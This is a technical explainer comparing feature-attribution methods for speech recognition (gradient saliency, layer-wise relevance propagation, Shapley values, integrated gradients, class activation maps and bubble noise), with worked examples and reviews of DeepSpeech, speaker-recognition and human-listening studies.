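# Feature attribution for speech recognition: masking methods and gradient saliency compared

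## Speech recognisers, spectrograms and attribution maps

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a computer program. Today these programs are neural networks that learn from large collections of transcribed recordings. Nobody can tell from their millions of internal weights why a particular recording produced a particular word. Feature attribution is one way to find out. An attribution method scores each part of a recording by how much it contributed to one piece of the output. Researchers first developed these methods for images, where the result is a heat map laid over a photograph, and later applied them to sound.

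Two kinds of attribution method are most relevant here. Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the sound, run the recogniser again and record how the output changes. Gradient methods leave the sound unchanged and use the network's equations to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input value. The two can give quite different results for the same recording, partly because of what recognisers take as input and how they produce text.

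### What the recogniser takes in

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure, commonly 16,000 per second. Some networks, such as wav2vec 2.0, read this list directly. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Speech Models*, point out that people can make out timing and loudness in a waveform but can rarely tell one speech sound from another by its frequencies. A spectrogram makes the frequencies visible. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, called frames, and measures how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. The resulting picture shows time from left to right and frequency from bottom to top, with darker cells where there is more energy.

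The frequency bands in a mel-spectrogram roughly follow human hearing, narrow at the low end and wide at the high end. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, which uses 80 bands. Its frames last 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so a second of speech becomes about 8,000 cells and the 30-second segment that Whisper processes at a time becomes about 240,000.

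Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress the spectrogram further. A cosine transform turns the logarithms of the band energies in a frame into a short list of coefficients. The first few describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and the later ones describe its finer detail. Each coefficient mixes all the frequency bands, which makes attributions hard to interpret. A high score on the twelfth coefficient, for example, does not point to a particular frequency.

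Take the word "soap" on a spectrogram. The /s/ is a fricative, a sound made by forcing air through a narrow gap, and it shows up as a patch of noise high in the picture. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, a paper that introduces a masking method of that name, put this energy typically above 4,000 Hz. The vowel follows as dark horizontal bands, its formants, which are the frequencies at which the speaker's throat and mouth resonate. For the vowel of "so" the same paper mentions bands near 500 and 1,200 Hz. Then comes the /p/, a plosive, for which the lips close and the sound stops. *Identifying sounds in spectrograms*, a phonetics guide from the University of Manitoba, describes the closure as a white blank and the release burst as something like a very thin fricative. (At the end of a word many English speakers never release the /p/, in which case there is no burst, and the evidence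 for the consonant lies in the blank and in the way the formants bend just before it.)

### From sound to text

Early end-to-end recognisers assign letters to frames, which are short slices of time. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes a network from the Chinese company Baidu that outputs, for each frame, a probability for every letter of the alphabet, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". Mozilla's DeepSpeech program uses the same design. Since a spoken letter usually lasts for several frames, the raw output is longer than the text. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) shortens it by merging repeated letters and then dropping the blanks, so six frames that read c, c, blank, a, t, t become "cat". A blank between double letters prevents them from being merged, so "hello" does not become "helo".

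During training CTC adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame sequences $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that collapse to the right text $Y$:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{a \,\to\, Y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

The product matters for attribution because it means that each frame's letter depends on the recording $X$, possibly on distant parts of it, but never on the letters chosen for other frames. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which could equally well be transcribed as "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the next should be another "A" rather than an "r", but CTC cannot make that adjustment.

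Deep Speech corrects some of the network's errors with a separate language model, a program built from counts of word sequences in written text. In one example from Hannun and colleagues, the network alone produces "bostin" and the language model corrects it to "boston". An attribution map computed on the network would explain the letters of "bostin". It would not explain the second "o" in "boston", because that letter came from the language model, which has no access to the recording.

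Whisper has no such division of labour. An encoder turns the mel-spectrogram into an internal representation, and a decoder writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The decoder is autoregressive: the probability of token $y_i$ is

$$p(y_i \mid X, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

so everything it has already written bears on what it writes next. If the text so far reads "wash your hands with", the decoder may well favour "soap" before the /s/ has contributed anything. Radford and colleagues wanted this effect. They call the decoder an audio-conditional language model, and they trained it with some of the preceding transcript as extra context so that it might use that text where the audio is ambiguous.

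Early Whisper models tended to insert plausible names for the speaker, which were almost always wrong. The models had learned to do this because many transcripts on the internet include the speaker's name, although thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal it. A short round of further training on transcripts without speaker names fixed the problem. Even for an invented name, an attribution map would have had a highest-scoring patch of sound, and a reader who did not know how the models had learned to add names could have mistaken that patch for evidence.

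### An attribution map and the two basic formulas

*Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) defines attribution maps for a recogniser that reads spectrograms, and its definition is general enough for the other methods too. The input is a grid $\mathbf{X}$ of $T$ time frames by $F$ frequency bands. Each token $y_i$ has its own attribution map $\mathbf{S}_i$, a grid of the same size with one score for each time-frequency cell. With an autoregressive model, one can also score the earlier tokens, as the SPES method does.

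Gradient saliency in its plainest form fills the grid with derivatives. Write $S_c(\mathbf{X})$ for the score that the network gives to the letter or token $c$. The version that Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied to Mozilla's DeepSpeech is

$$A_{t,f} = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(\mathbf{X})}{\partial X_{t,f}} \right|.$$

Gradient saliency computes the whole grid in one backward pass, so it is fast, but it needs access to the network's internals. Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards whether more energy in a cell would raise or lower the output. The score is also not multiplied by the cell's energy, so a nearly silent cell can score high if adding a little sound there would change the output a lot. Two related methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, do take the input values into account.

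Occlusion replaces a region and reruns the model. Let $\mathbf{M}$ be a mask with 1 in the cells to keep and 0 in the cells of region $R$, and let $\mathbf{B}$ hold the replacement values. Then

$$\mathbf{X}' = \mathbf{M} \odot \mathbf{X} + (1 - \mathbf{M}) \odot \mathbf{B}, \qquad D_R = S_c(\mathbf{X}) - S_c(\mathbf{X}'),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. The first equation appears in this form in *CoLaX* (2026), a paper on classifying time series and not on speech, and it covers nearly every masking method. $D_R$ is the drop in score, and it goes to the hidden region. Some methods turn the bookkeeping round and credit the cells that stayed visible with whatever probability survives.

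The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in a cell, while occlusion measures the effect of removal. The two agree for a small enough change, because the drop is then close to the sum over the region of each derivative times the change in that cell. But removing a sound is seldom a small change. In an invented example, a model's probability for "soap" is $\sigma(x - 4)$, where $x$ is the strength of the /s/ noise and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. At $x = 10$ the probability is 0.998 and the derivative is about 0.002. A little more or less noise barely changes the probability, so gradient saliency would rate the /s/ as almost irrelevant. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the probability to 0.018, so occlusion would rate the /s/ as decisive.

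Occlusion can also miss important cues when they are redundant. Suppose the same model adds two cues, $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, each with strength 10. Hiding either one lowers the probability by only about 0.002, while hiding both lowers it substantially. Speech contains many redundant cues, so many masking methods hide random combinations of regions and average the results, which takes hundreds or thousands of model runs for a single recording.

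Markert and colleagues concluded from their comparison that gradient and perturbation methods measure different things. Two maps can therefore disagree even if both were computed correctly. A phrase like "the part of the sound that mattered" is incomplete unless the reader knows which quantity the researchers measured.

### Four choices behind every map

Anyone who computes an attribution map must choose an input representation, a unit to score, a replacement value and an output to track, as well as a formula.

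An attribution map usually uses the same representation as the recogniser's input, but not always. Fucci and colleagues, in their paper on acoustic features, criticise earlier work that explained two recognisers through raw waveforms, although one takes spectrograms and the other MFCCs. A waveform map shows when the input mattered but not at which frequency. Conversely, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, put an inverse spectrogram transform in front of a waveform model to obtain spectrogram maps.

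Attribution units range from one waveform sample to a whole word. Gradient methods score every input value, and researchers can add up the scores over longer stretches afterwards. With perturbation methods, researchers must first choose which units to hide. Hiding whole words gives readable results but assumes that the model works in words. Fucci and colleagues prefer to score small units and group them later using forced alignment, which automatically matches a transcript to the times at which its words occur.

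A replacement value is hard to choose because no sound is obviously neutral. Silence is a common candidate, but the gap before the burst of a /p/ is already silent, so replacing it with silence changes nothing and it always scores zero, even if the model relies on it. SPES writes zeros into a normalised spectrogram, where zero stands for the average energy of the utterance, which would fill that gap with sound. Other methods use white noise, typical values from the training data or, in *CoLaX*, a straight line drawn between the neighbouring values. Later experiments compare several replacement sounds directly. Plain gradient saliency needs no replacement value, but integrated gradients needs a reference input, which raises the same problem.

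The output can be the probability of one letter in one frame, the probability of one token, the whole distribution over possible tokens, or whether a word in the transcript changed. For recognisers like Whisper, the natural choice is the token probability, but a token is often only part of a word. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) examines why a model chose one word over another, so it has to combine token probabilities into word probabilities before comparing them.

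### Why speech is harder than images

An image classifier takes a picture of fixed size and returns one label from a fixed list. Speech recognition differs in several ways. The number of input values is perhaps the least important difference, and the redundancy among those values causes more trouble. Neighbouring Whisper frames share 15 of their 25 milliseconds, and a formant runs through many frames and several bands, so any single cell has a tiny influence that is easily lost in noise. Shen and colleagues suspect that this is why most of the maps they tested were unstable, although their evidence comes from models that classify recordings (by speaker, for example) and not from recognisers that write text.

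The output is also a sequence whose length can change. Masking half a second of sound may remove two words from the transcript or add one, so that the seventh token of the new transcript no longer corresponds to the seventh token of the old. SPES avoids this by feeding the model the original earlier tokens and measuring only how the probabilities for the next token shift. The score therefore assumes that masking has not changed any earlier token, whereas in real use a masked sound early in the sentence could cause errors throughout the rest of the transcript.

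A recogniser can also predict a word from context. If "wash your hands with" makes "soap" likely, hiding the entire word in the audio may barely lower its probability. The low score would be correct, since the model did not need the sound, but a method that missed the relevant region would also give a low score. Scores for the earlier tokens help to distinguish the two cases. CTC models are simpler in this respect, but *CR-CTC* (2024) notes that plain CTC recognises speech markedly less well than systems that model the links between output labels.

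### How to tell a good map from a bad one

Nobody knows in advance which cells a recogniser used, so researchers judge maps by indirect criteria. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect, such as the phonetics of /s/. Reliability, which Shen and colleagues borrow from psychological measurement, is whether a method gives the same map when repeated under similar conditions.

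An attribution map can easily have one of these three properties without the others. A program that always highlighted the loudest cells would be perfectly reliable and often quite plausible, without using the recogniser at all. A strange-looking map may be faithful to a recogniser that works in a strange way. Of the three, plausibility is the weakest evidence about the model and the easiest to show in a figure.

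The usual check on faithfulness is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored cells first and measures how fast the output gets worse. If the map is right, the transcript should get worse early. In their version for SPES, Fucci and colleagues set the top-ranked cells of each sentence to zero in steps of 5 per cent, and the recogniser transcribes the entire test set again at every step. They plot the word error rate (WER), the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, and take the area under the curve. A larger area is better because it means errors rose sooner. They cap the rate at 100 per cent because a damaged recording can set off long stretches of invented text. An earlier version of the test added noise to the cells for one word and required the other words to stay unchanged. That requirement is reasonable for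 a frame-by-frame recogniser but not for an autoregressive one, where one wrong word can change the next.

WER is a crude measure for this purpose. It counts harmless differences of style as errors, and Radford and colleagues saw it fall by up to half on some datasets once they had standardised spelling and formatting. *Listening with Attention (2026)* raises a different objection, that crude masking breaks the continuity of speech, so some of the damage may come from the gaps themselves rather than the lost information. The deletion test also perturbs the input and has its own replacement value. If the test fills gaps with zeros, a masking method that does the same has already used the test's perturbation to produce its attribution map, while gradient methods have not. This may account for part of the margin when a masking method beats a gradient method on deletion.

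## Gradient maps: the DeepSpeech study

Markert and colleagues computed attribution maps for one recogniser, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, using gradient saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation and Shapley values. The results are now of historical interest, since DeepSpeech's network is not autoregressive, unlike later recognisers such as Whisper. However, the formulas are still used, and DeepSpeech's design is simple enough that one can trace fairly well why the maps disagree.

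### 494 inputs for one letter

DeepSpeech first turns each frame of the recording into 26 MFCCs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the frames in order and carries a memory from one to the next, then outputs letter probabilities, and a language model corrects the text. Markert and colleagues explain only the LSTM. For each frame, the LSTM receives that frame, the nine before it and the nine after it, a total of 19 × 26 = 494 numbers, and returns 28 probabilities, one for each letter of the alphabet, the space and the hyphen.

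An attribution map for one letter is therefore a grid of 494 scores. The windows of neighbouring frames overlap almost entirely, so a single coefficient gets up to 19 scores, one for each letter it helped to choose. The authors propose three ways to plot them. A plot can show a single position in the window, such as the current frame's influence on its own letter, add up one frame's influence on all the letters around it, or add up the influence of all 19 frames on one letter. Their main figure adds up all 19 frames. This sum is easy to read, but with relevance propagation and Shapley values, positive and negative scores from different frames can cancel. Gradient saliency uses absolute values, so its scores can't cancel, and the plots for the three attribution methods are not quite comparable.

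### The three formulas

Gradient saliency is simply the absolute derivative of the letter's probability with respect to each of the 494 coefficients.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the letter's probability at the output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each unit splits its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Let $z_{vu}$ be the signal that unit $u$ sent to unit $v$, which is the activation of $u$ times the weight of the connection, and let $b_v$ be the constant bias of $v$. Then

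$$R_u = \sum_v \frac{z_{vu}}{\sum_{u'} z_{vu'} + b_v} \, R_v ,$$

apart from a small constant that stabilises the division. A unit with no bias that received signals of 3 and 1 passes three quarters of its relevance to one source and a quarter to the other. Markert and colleagues left the stabilising constant at their software's default and warn that the maps may be highly sensitive to it.

LRP is closely related to the gradient, though it looks quite different. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the original LRP rules, without the stabilising constant, are equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, up to a scaling factor. An earlier version of that work, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), states that this equivalence requires every activation function in the network to be piecewise linear. LSTM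 gates use smooth activation functions, so for DeepSpeech "gradient times input" only roughly approximates LRP.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the 494 coefficients, and the payout is the gap between the letter's probability for the real input and its probability for a background input. Start from the background, switch the coefficients to their real values one at a time in random order, and note how far the probability moves when coefficient $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

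$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(F - |S| - 1)!}{F!} \, \bigl[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all coefficients, $F = 494$ is their number, and $f(S)$ is the letter's probability when only the coefficients in $S$ have their real values. (The paper prints the weight in a shorter form, which is correct only if $|S|$ also counts the coefficient under examination. Otherwise the empty set leads to a division by zero.) An exact calculation would need $2^{494}$ sets, a number with 149 digits, so the authors sampled random combinations. This makes Shapley values a perturbation method, with a replacement value like any other. Markert and colleagues used the median coefficients of frames that DeepSpeech had transcribed as letters.

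### Where the maps agreed and where they did not

The DeepSpeech study applied all three methods to 360 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. It illustrates the findings with one recorded sentence and states that the others behave similarly, but it reports no averages.

Gradient saliency and LRP both give higher scores to frames nine to fourteen of the window (the current frame and the five after it) than to the first eight. The authors suggest that the LSTM already stores information about the past, so the frames ahead carry more new information. This is plausible. Each map covers only the window that enters the network at one step and leaves out whatever affects the letter through the network's memory, so a low score for the early frames does not show that the earlier sound was unimportant.

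LRP and gradient saliency disagree about which coefficients matter most. LRP puts most of its relevance on the first ten. Gradient saliency is high for the lowest coefficients and some of the highest, and lower from about the fifth to the twentieth. Markert and colleagues explain this by the input values, which LRP takes into account and gradient saliency ignores. The high coefficients of speech tend to be small, so if LRP behaves roughly like gradient times input, those with large gradients will score high on gradient saliency and low on LRP.

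Shapley values show a different pattern. They spread evenly over all frames and coefficients, and they differ clearly between frames that DeepSpeech transcribed as letters and frames it transcribed as spaces. The authors suspect that their background sample contributed to both results. It came only from letter frames, so replacing a coefficient in a silent frame adds something speech-like where there was none, while in a letter frame it swaps one speech-like value for another. They also attribute the small size of each score to the number of features. The scores must add up to a gap of at most 1, so 494 of them average no more than 0.002, but this doesn't explain why they are spread evenly. Sampling noise could also give every cell a similar magnitude, and the paper does not state how many samples the authors drew.

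The authors could not name a best method. They lean towards LRP because it is fast and its maps are detailed, but neither speed nor detail indicates whether a map is faithful. They ran no deletion test, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which features the network should have used. They also tried the maps on adversarial examples, which are recordings that an attacker has altered slightly to make the recogniser produce a different transcript. The gradient-based maps had larger values for these recordings, especially in the highest coefficients. The Shapley maps differed mainly in the opening frames, where an unaltered recording is silent and the attacker's noise stands out. The authors believe such differences could help detect attacks, but they report no detection rate.

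### Why a coefficient is not a frequency

If $E_m$ is the energy in mel band $m$ and there are $M$ bands, then coefficient $k$ of a frame is, up to a constant,

$$c_k = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log E_m \, \cos\!\left( \frac{\pi k (m - \tfrac12)}{M} \right).$$

For $k = 1$ the cosine falls from nearly +1 in the lowest band to nearly −1 in the highest, so the coefficient increases with low-frequency energy and decreases with high-frequency energy. It is large for a vowel and lower for an /s/. For $k = 2$ the cosine is positive at both ends of the spectrum and negative in the middle. For $k = 12$ it changes sign twelve times between the lowest band and the highest. If the energy rises in a single band, at 5,000 Hz for instance, nearly all the coefficients change.

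The vertical axis of the main figure in Markert and colleagues' paper shows coefficients, so a high score at either end does not locate a cue at any particular frequency. The caption nevertheless describes gradient saliency as highest "at low and high frequencies".

One can convert such a map if it still has its signs. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the log energy of band $m$ is the sum over $k$ of $\partial S_c / \partial c_k$ times the cosine above. A map of absolute values lacks the signs needed for this sum. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) similarly converts relevance scores for audio classifiers that read raw waveforms, from the waveform to frequency or to time and frequency together.

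### Integrated gradients, step by step

Markert and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, although the method already existed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed it for cases where the derivative at the input is misleading because the output has levelled off (*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017).

The user begins by choosing a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal. For photographs this is usually a black image, and the network's score for it should be close to zero. The next step is to draw a straight path from the reference to the real input $x$, through the points $x' + \alpha (x - x')$ with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. On a spectrogram every cell then moves in proportion from its reference value to its real one. At many points along the path, the program computes the derivative of the score with respect to each input value. It averages these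 derivatives and multiplies each average by the distance that the input value has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. The scores should add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If the total is off, the sum has too few points. A correct total does not show that the method has divided it correctly among the inputs.

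Other paths from reference to input would also give scores that add up, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes some. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path for its symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. They argued from axioms like this because they had found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input.

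### Two redundant cues

In a simple version of the earlier example of two redundant cues, the recogniser scores a word by the formula $S = \min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the cues, such as the noise of an /s/ and the bend in the formants beside it. In this recording both equal 1, so $S = 1$, and either cue alone would give the same score. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with this behaviour to show that gradients and perturbations can both fail in the same case.

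At the point (1, 1) the sum is 2. The score stops rising once the sum reaches 1, so the gradient is 0 for both $a$ and $b$. Hiding $a$ alone leaves the score at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and hiding $b$ alone gives the same result. Hiding both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, with silence at (0, 0) as the reference, follow the path $(\alpha, \alpha)$, along which the score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative for each cue is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. With ten evenly spaced points, five derivatives are 1 and five are 0, so the average is 0.5. Each cue changes by 1 along the path, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the cues can be added. In either order, the first cue raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each cue again gets 0.5.

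The table compares this case with two others. In one, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a single cue is stronger than it needs to be. In the other, the score is a product, so the word needs both cues.

| Method | One strong cue: $\min(1, a)$, $a = 2$ | Two redundant cues: $\min(1, a + b)$, $a = b = 1$ | Both cues needed: $a \times b$, $a = b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
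| Hiding one cue at a time | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values from zero | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The plain gradient misses important cues when the model's output is saturated, and so does hiding one cue at a time when other cues carry the same information. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid both problems, but they give redundant cues the same scores as cues that are necessary for recognising the word. Finding out whether a recogniser could manage without the /s/ therefore still requires hiding the /s/.

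The LRP rule given above also fails on this network, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with stepping over flat regions. Shrikumar and colleagues define the score as $1 - h$, with $h = \max(0, 1 - a - b)$. At (1, 1), $h$ is 0 and receives no relevance. The constant 1 receives all the relevance, so both cues get 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0, because the gradient is 0 at this point.

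The good results in the table also depend on the reference. If the reference sound already contains cue $b$, the path runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the score is 1 along the whole path, and integrated gradients assign 0 to both cues. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases to compute scores for several references. Even zero is an odd choice for MFCCs, because a frame whose coefficients are all zero has equal energy in every band, rather than being silent, unless the program has normalised the coefficients beforehand.

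Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path and so determines the score, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. If the two values are equal, the function has no derivative anywhere along the straight path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns of this problem for networks built with maximum functions, which are very common.

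Shapley values take more computation than integrated gradients. One random order of the coefficients in a DeepSpeech window takes 494 runs of the network, and one order of the cells in Whisper's 30-second spectrogram would take about 240,000. Integrated gradients need a few hundred gradient computations at most, whatever the size of the input, and researchers have since applied them to Whisper. Shapley values also mix real and background values in combinations that may resemble nothing in the training data, such as a DeepSpeech frame with some coefficients from speech and others from a median. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that such combinations produce artefacts.

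### Altered inputs: spoken digits and voices

The DeepSpeech study did not check its gradient maps against the network's behaviour. The experiments that follow include this check, but they use classifiers rather than models that transcribe speech.

In *AudioMNIST* (2018), Becker and colleagues published 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits and trained networks to identify either the digit or the speaker's sex from waveforms or spectrograms. They used LRP maps to form hypotheses, then altered the recordings to test them. The maps for the speaker's sex suggested that the spectrogram network relied on the pitch of the voice and its overtones. To test this, they rescaled the frequency axis to give male voices a typically female pitch and female voices a typically male one. Accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, so the network was mostly choosing the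 opposite sex, as the hypothesis predicts.

For digits, the researchers set 1 per cent of the waveform samples to zero. Accuracy stayed at 92 per cent when they picked the samples at random, but fell to 85 per cent with the loudest samples and 77 per cent with those LRP rated most relevant. Loudness accounts for almost half of this 15-point drop but does not explain the rest. Many deletion tests compare a map only with random removal, which here would have attributed the whole drop to the map. The researchers found it hard to link the digit maps to particular speech sounds. In a user study, listeners could interpret the maps better as sound than as pictures.

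Work on speaker recognition used another family of gradient methods, class activation maps, which require a network with convolutional layers. Such a layer turns the spectrogram into a stack of smaller pictures, its channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights every channel $A^k$ by the average derivative of the class score $y$ over that channel, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part:

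$$\mathrm{map} = \max\!\left(0, \sum_k w_k A^k \right), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of points in the channel. Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive derivatives and weights them before averaging. Layer-CAM does not average at all: every point in a channel has its own derivative as its weight. Score-CAM needs no derivatives. It masks the input with each channel in turn and takes the resulting probability as that channel's weight.

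*Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Layer-CAM on a network trained to recognise 5,994 speakers. On recordings of one person, the three methods scored almost the same in a deletion test. The researchers then joined recordings of different people and used each map to suppress everything except the target speaker. When one other speaker followed the target, the network identified the target in 49.15 per cent of cases without a mask. A Layer-CAM mask that combined all four blocks of the network raised this to 71.55 per cent, while Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM masks lowered it slightly, to 47.70 and 47.50 per cent. When the target came between two stretches of another voice, Layer-CAM raised accuracy from 15.35 to 44.60 per cent, and the other two methods raised it only to 16.10 per cent.

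Li and colleagues concluded that Layer-CAM is the only valid method of the three. They also wrote that it helps at every layer, but this contradicts their own results, in which a mask from the first block alone cut accuracy from 49.15 to 6.75 per cent.

In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, a follow-up by another group, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) compared Layer-CAM with the original Grad-CAM on a similar network. Their results further qualify the verdict. They first revised the deletion test. Most cells in a map have scores near zero, so once the important cells are gone, the test removes the rest in practically random order, which makes the final figure noisy. Their version stops at a threshold and gives more weight to early losses of accuracy. Layer-CAM scored higher at the first three layers (15.50 against 10.14 at the first), and Grad-CAM scored slightly higher at the fourth (10.12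 against 9.52).

They also joined two voices in a single example. At the last layer, Grad-CAM put 76 per cent of its map on the first speaker's half when the target was the first speaker, and 20 per cent when it was the second. The figures for Layer-CAM were closer together, at 58 and 48 per cent. This nearly reverses the 2022 result, but one example is weak evidence against 2,000 recordings, and Grad-CAM is a different method from Grad-CAM++. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion scores favour maps from early layers, which are fine-grained and follow the formants. Maps from late layers are coarse and also cover silence. When both hide the same number of cells, the early map removes more speech, so it has an advantage even if the late map is better at finding the right speaker.

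## Noise masks: random bubbles and trained mask generators

Bubble noise is a perturbation method that needs only recordings and responses, so researchers can use it on people as well as recognisers. They bury a recording in loud noise, open random holes in the noise, and identify which holes tend to coincide with correct recognition. Mandel (2016) used it in *Directly Comparing the Listening Strategies of Humans and Machines* to compare human listeners with a recogniser on the same eight sentences. Trinh and Mandel (2021) published a longer study under the same title, and the SPES paper later used bubble noise as a baseline.

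### Opening holes in the noise

In the longer study, Trinh and Mandel begin with noise whose spectrum resembles that of speech. For human listeners they set it 24 decibels above the recording, about 250 times the power of the speech, which makes every word unintelligible. They then reduce the noise by up to 80 decibels inside oval regions of the spectrogram, called bubbles, placed at random times and frequencies. The speech inside a bubble is almost clean. Each bubble is 350 milliseconds wide at its widest. Its height follows a frequency scale based on human hearing, so a bubble spans more hertz at the top of the spectrogram than at the bottom.

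Each noisy copy of the recording has its own set of bubbles, and a human or machine listener tries to recognise the words in every copy. The number of bubbles controls the difficulty. The researchers aimed for roughly half the answers to be correct, because if all were right or all were wrong, there would be no variation to correlate with the bubbles' positions. For people, a program removed 2 per cent of the bubbles after each correct answer and added 2.3 per cent after each mistake. For recognisers, the researchers fixed the number in advance.

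In each copy, every point of the spectrogram has an audibility from 0 (full noise) to 1 (no noise). Audibility is proportional to the noise reduction in decibels, so a point where the noise has dropped by 40 of the possible 80 decibels has an audibility of 0.5.

### The correlation and its threshold

Take one word and one point of the spectrogram. Let $n_1$ be the number of copies in which the listener recognised the word and $n_0$ the number in which the listener did not. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the mean audibility of the point in these two groups, and $s$ the standard deviation of its audibility over all copies. The point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the variables has only two values, is

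$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s} \sqrt{\frac{n_0 n_1}{(n_0 + n_1)^2}}, \qquad t = r \sqrt{\frac{n_0 + n_1 - 2}{1 - r^2}},$$

where $t$ is the statistic that tests whether $r$ differs from zero.

Suppose a recogniser gets a word right in 100 of 200 copies. The mean audibility at one point is 0.6 in those copies and 0.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The square root in the first formula is 0.5, so $r = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and $t$ is about 3.6. If the point had no effect, a $t$ this far from zero would occur about four times in 10,000.

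That would be convincing for a single point, but a map tests every point. With frames 16 milliseconds apart and about 500 frequencies in each, a two-second sentence has about 64,000 points. If the recogniser used none of them, about 640 would still pass a threshold of 0.01 by chance, and about 26 would pass a threshold of 0.0004. Dividing 0.01 by the number of points gives a much safer threshold of about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, which the example fails. A stricter threshold requires more copies. With 1,000 copies, the same correlation of 0.25 gives a $t$ of about 8.2 and passes easily.

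False positives are also hard to spot by eye. Neighbouring points lie under the same bubbles, so chance correlations come in patches and look much like real cues. Trinh and Mandel apply a level of 0.01 to each point separately in the longer study. (Their formula gives the area in one tail of the distribution, although they describe the test as two-sided. Chance alone would make 1 per cent of the points significantly positive and another 1 per cent significantly negative.)

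Because the bubbles are placed at random, a correlation that passes a strict threshold reflects an effect of uncovering that region. But the method does not distinguish redundant cues from necessary ones. Suppose each of two cues is audible in half of the copies, independently of the other. Each cue's audibility then correlates with recognition at 0.58, whether either cue is enough to recognize the word or both are necessary. Shapley values had the same limitation in the earlier example. Bubble maps do find both redundant cues, which hiding one cue at a time does not.

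### People, Gaussian mixtures and a neural network

The eight test sentences come from GRID, a collection of short sentences that follow a fixed pattern, such as "Bin red in E two again". Four people listened to a total of about 3,200 noisy copies and chose one of the eight sentences each time. Their maps highlight the glides at the start of "white" and "red", the burst of the /t/ in "two" and the first /s/ of "six", all cues expected from phonetics. The final /s/ of "six" does not appear consistently, although in one recording it is nearly as strong as the first.

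The choice of sentences also affected the maps. Only one of the eight sentences contains "green", so anyone who heard that word knew the rest of the sentence. The maps for the other words in that sentence therefore include the sound of "green". Context makes "soap" predictable after "wash your hands with" in the same way, but here the predictability came from the experimenters' choice of sentences.

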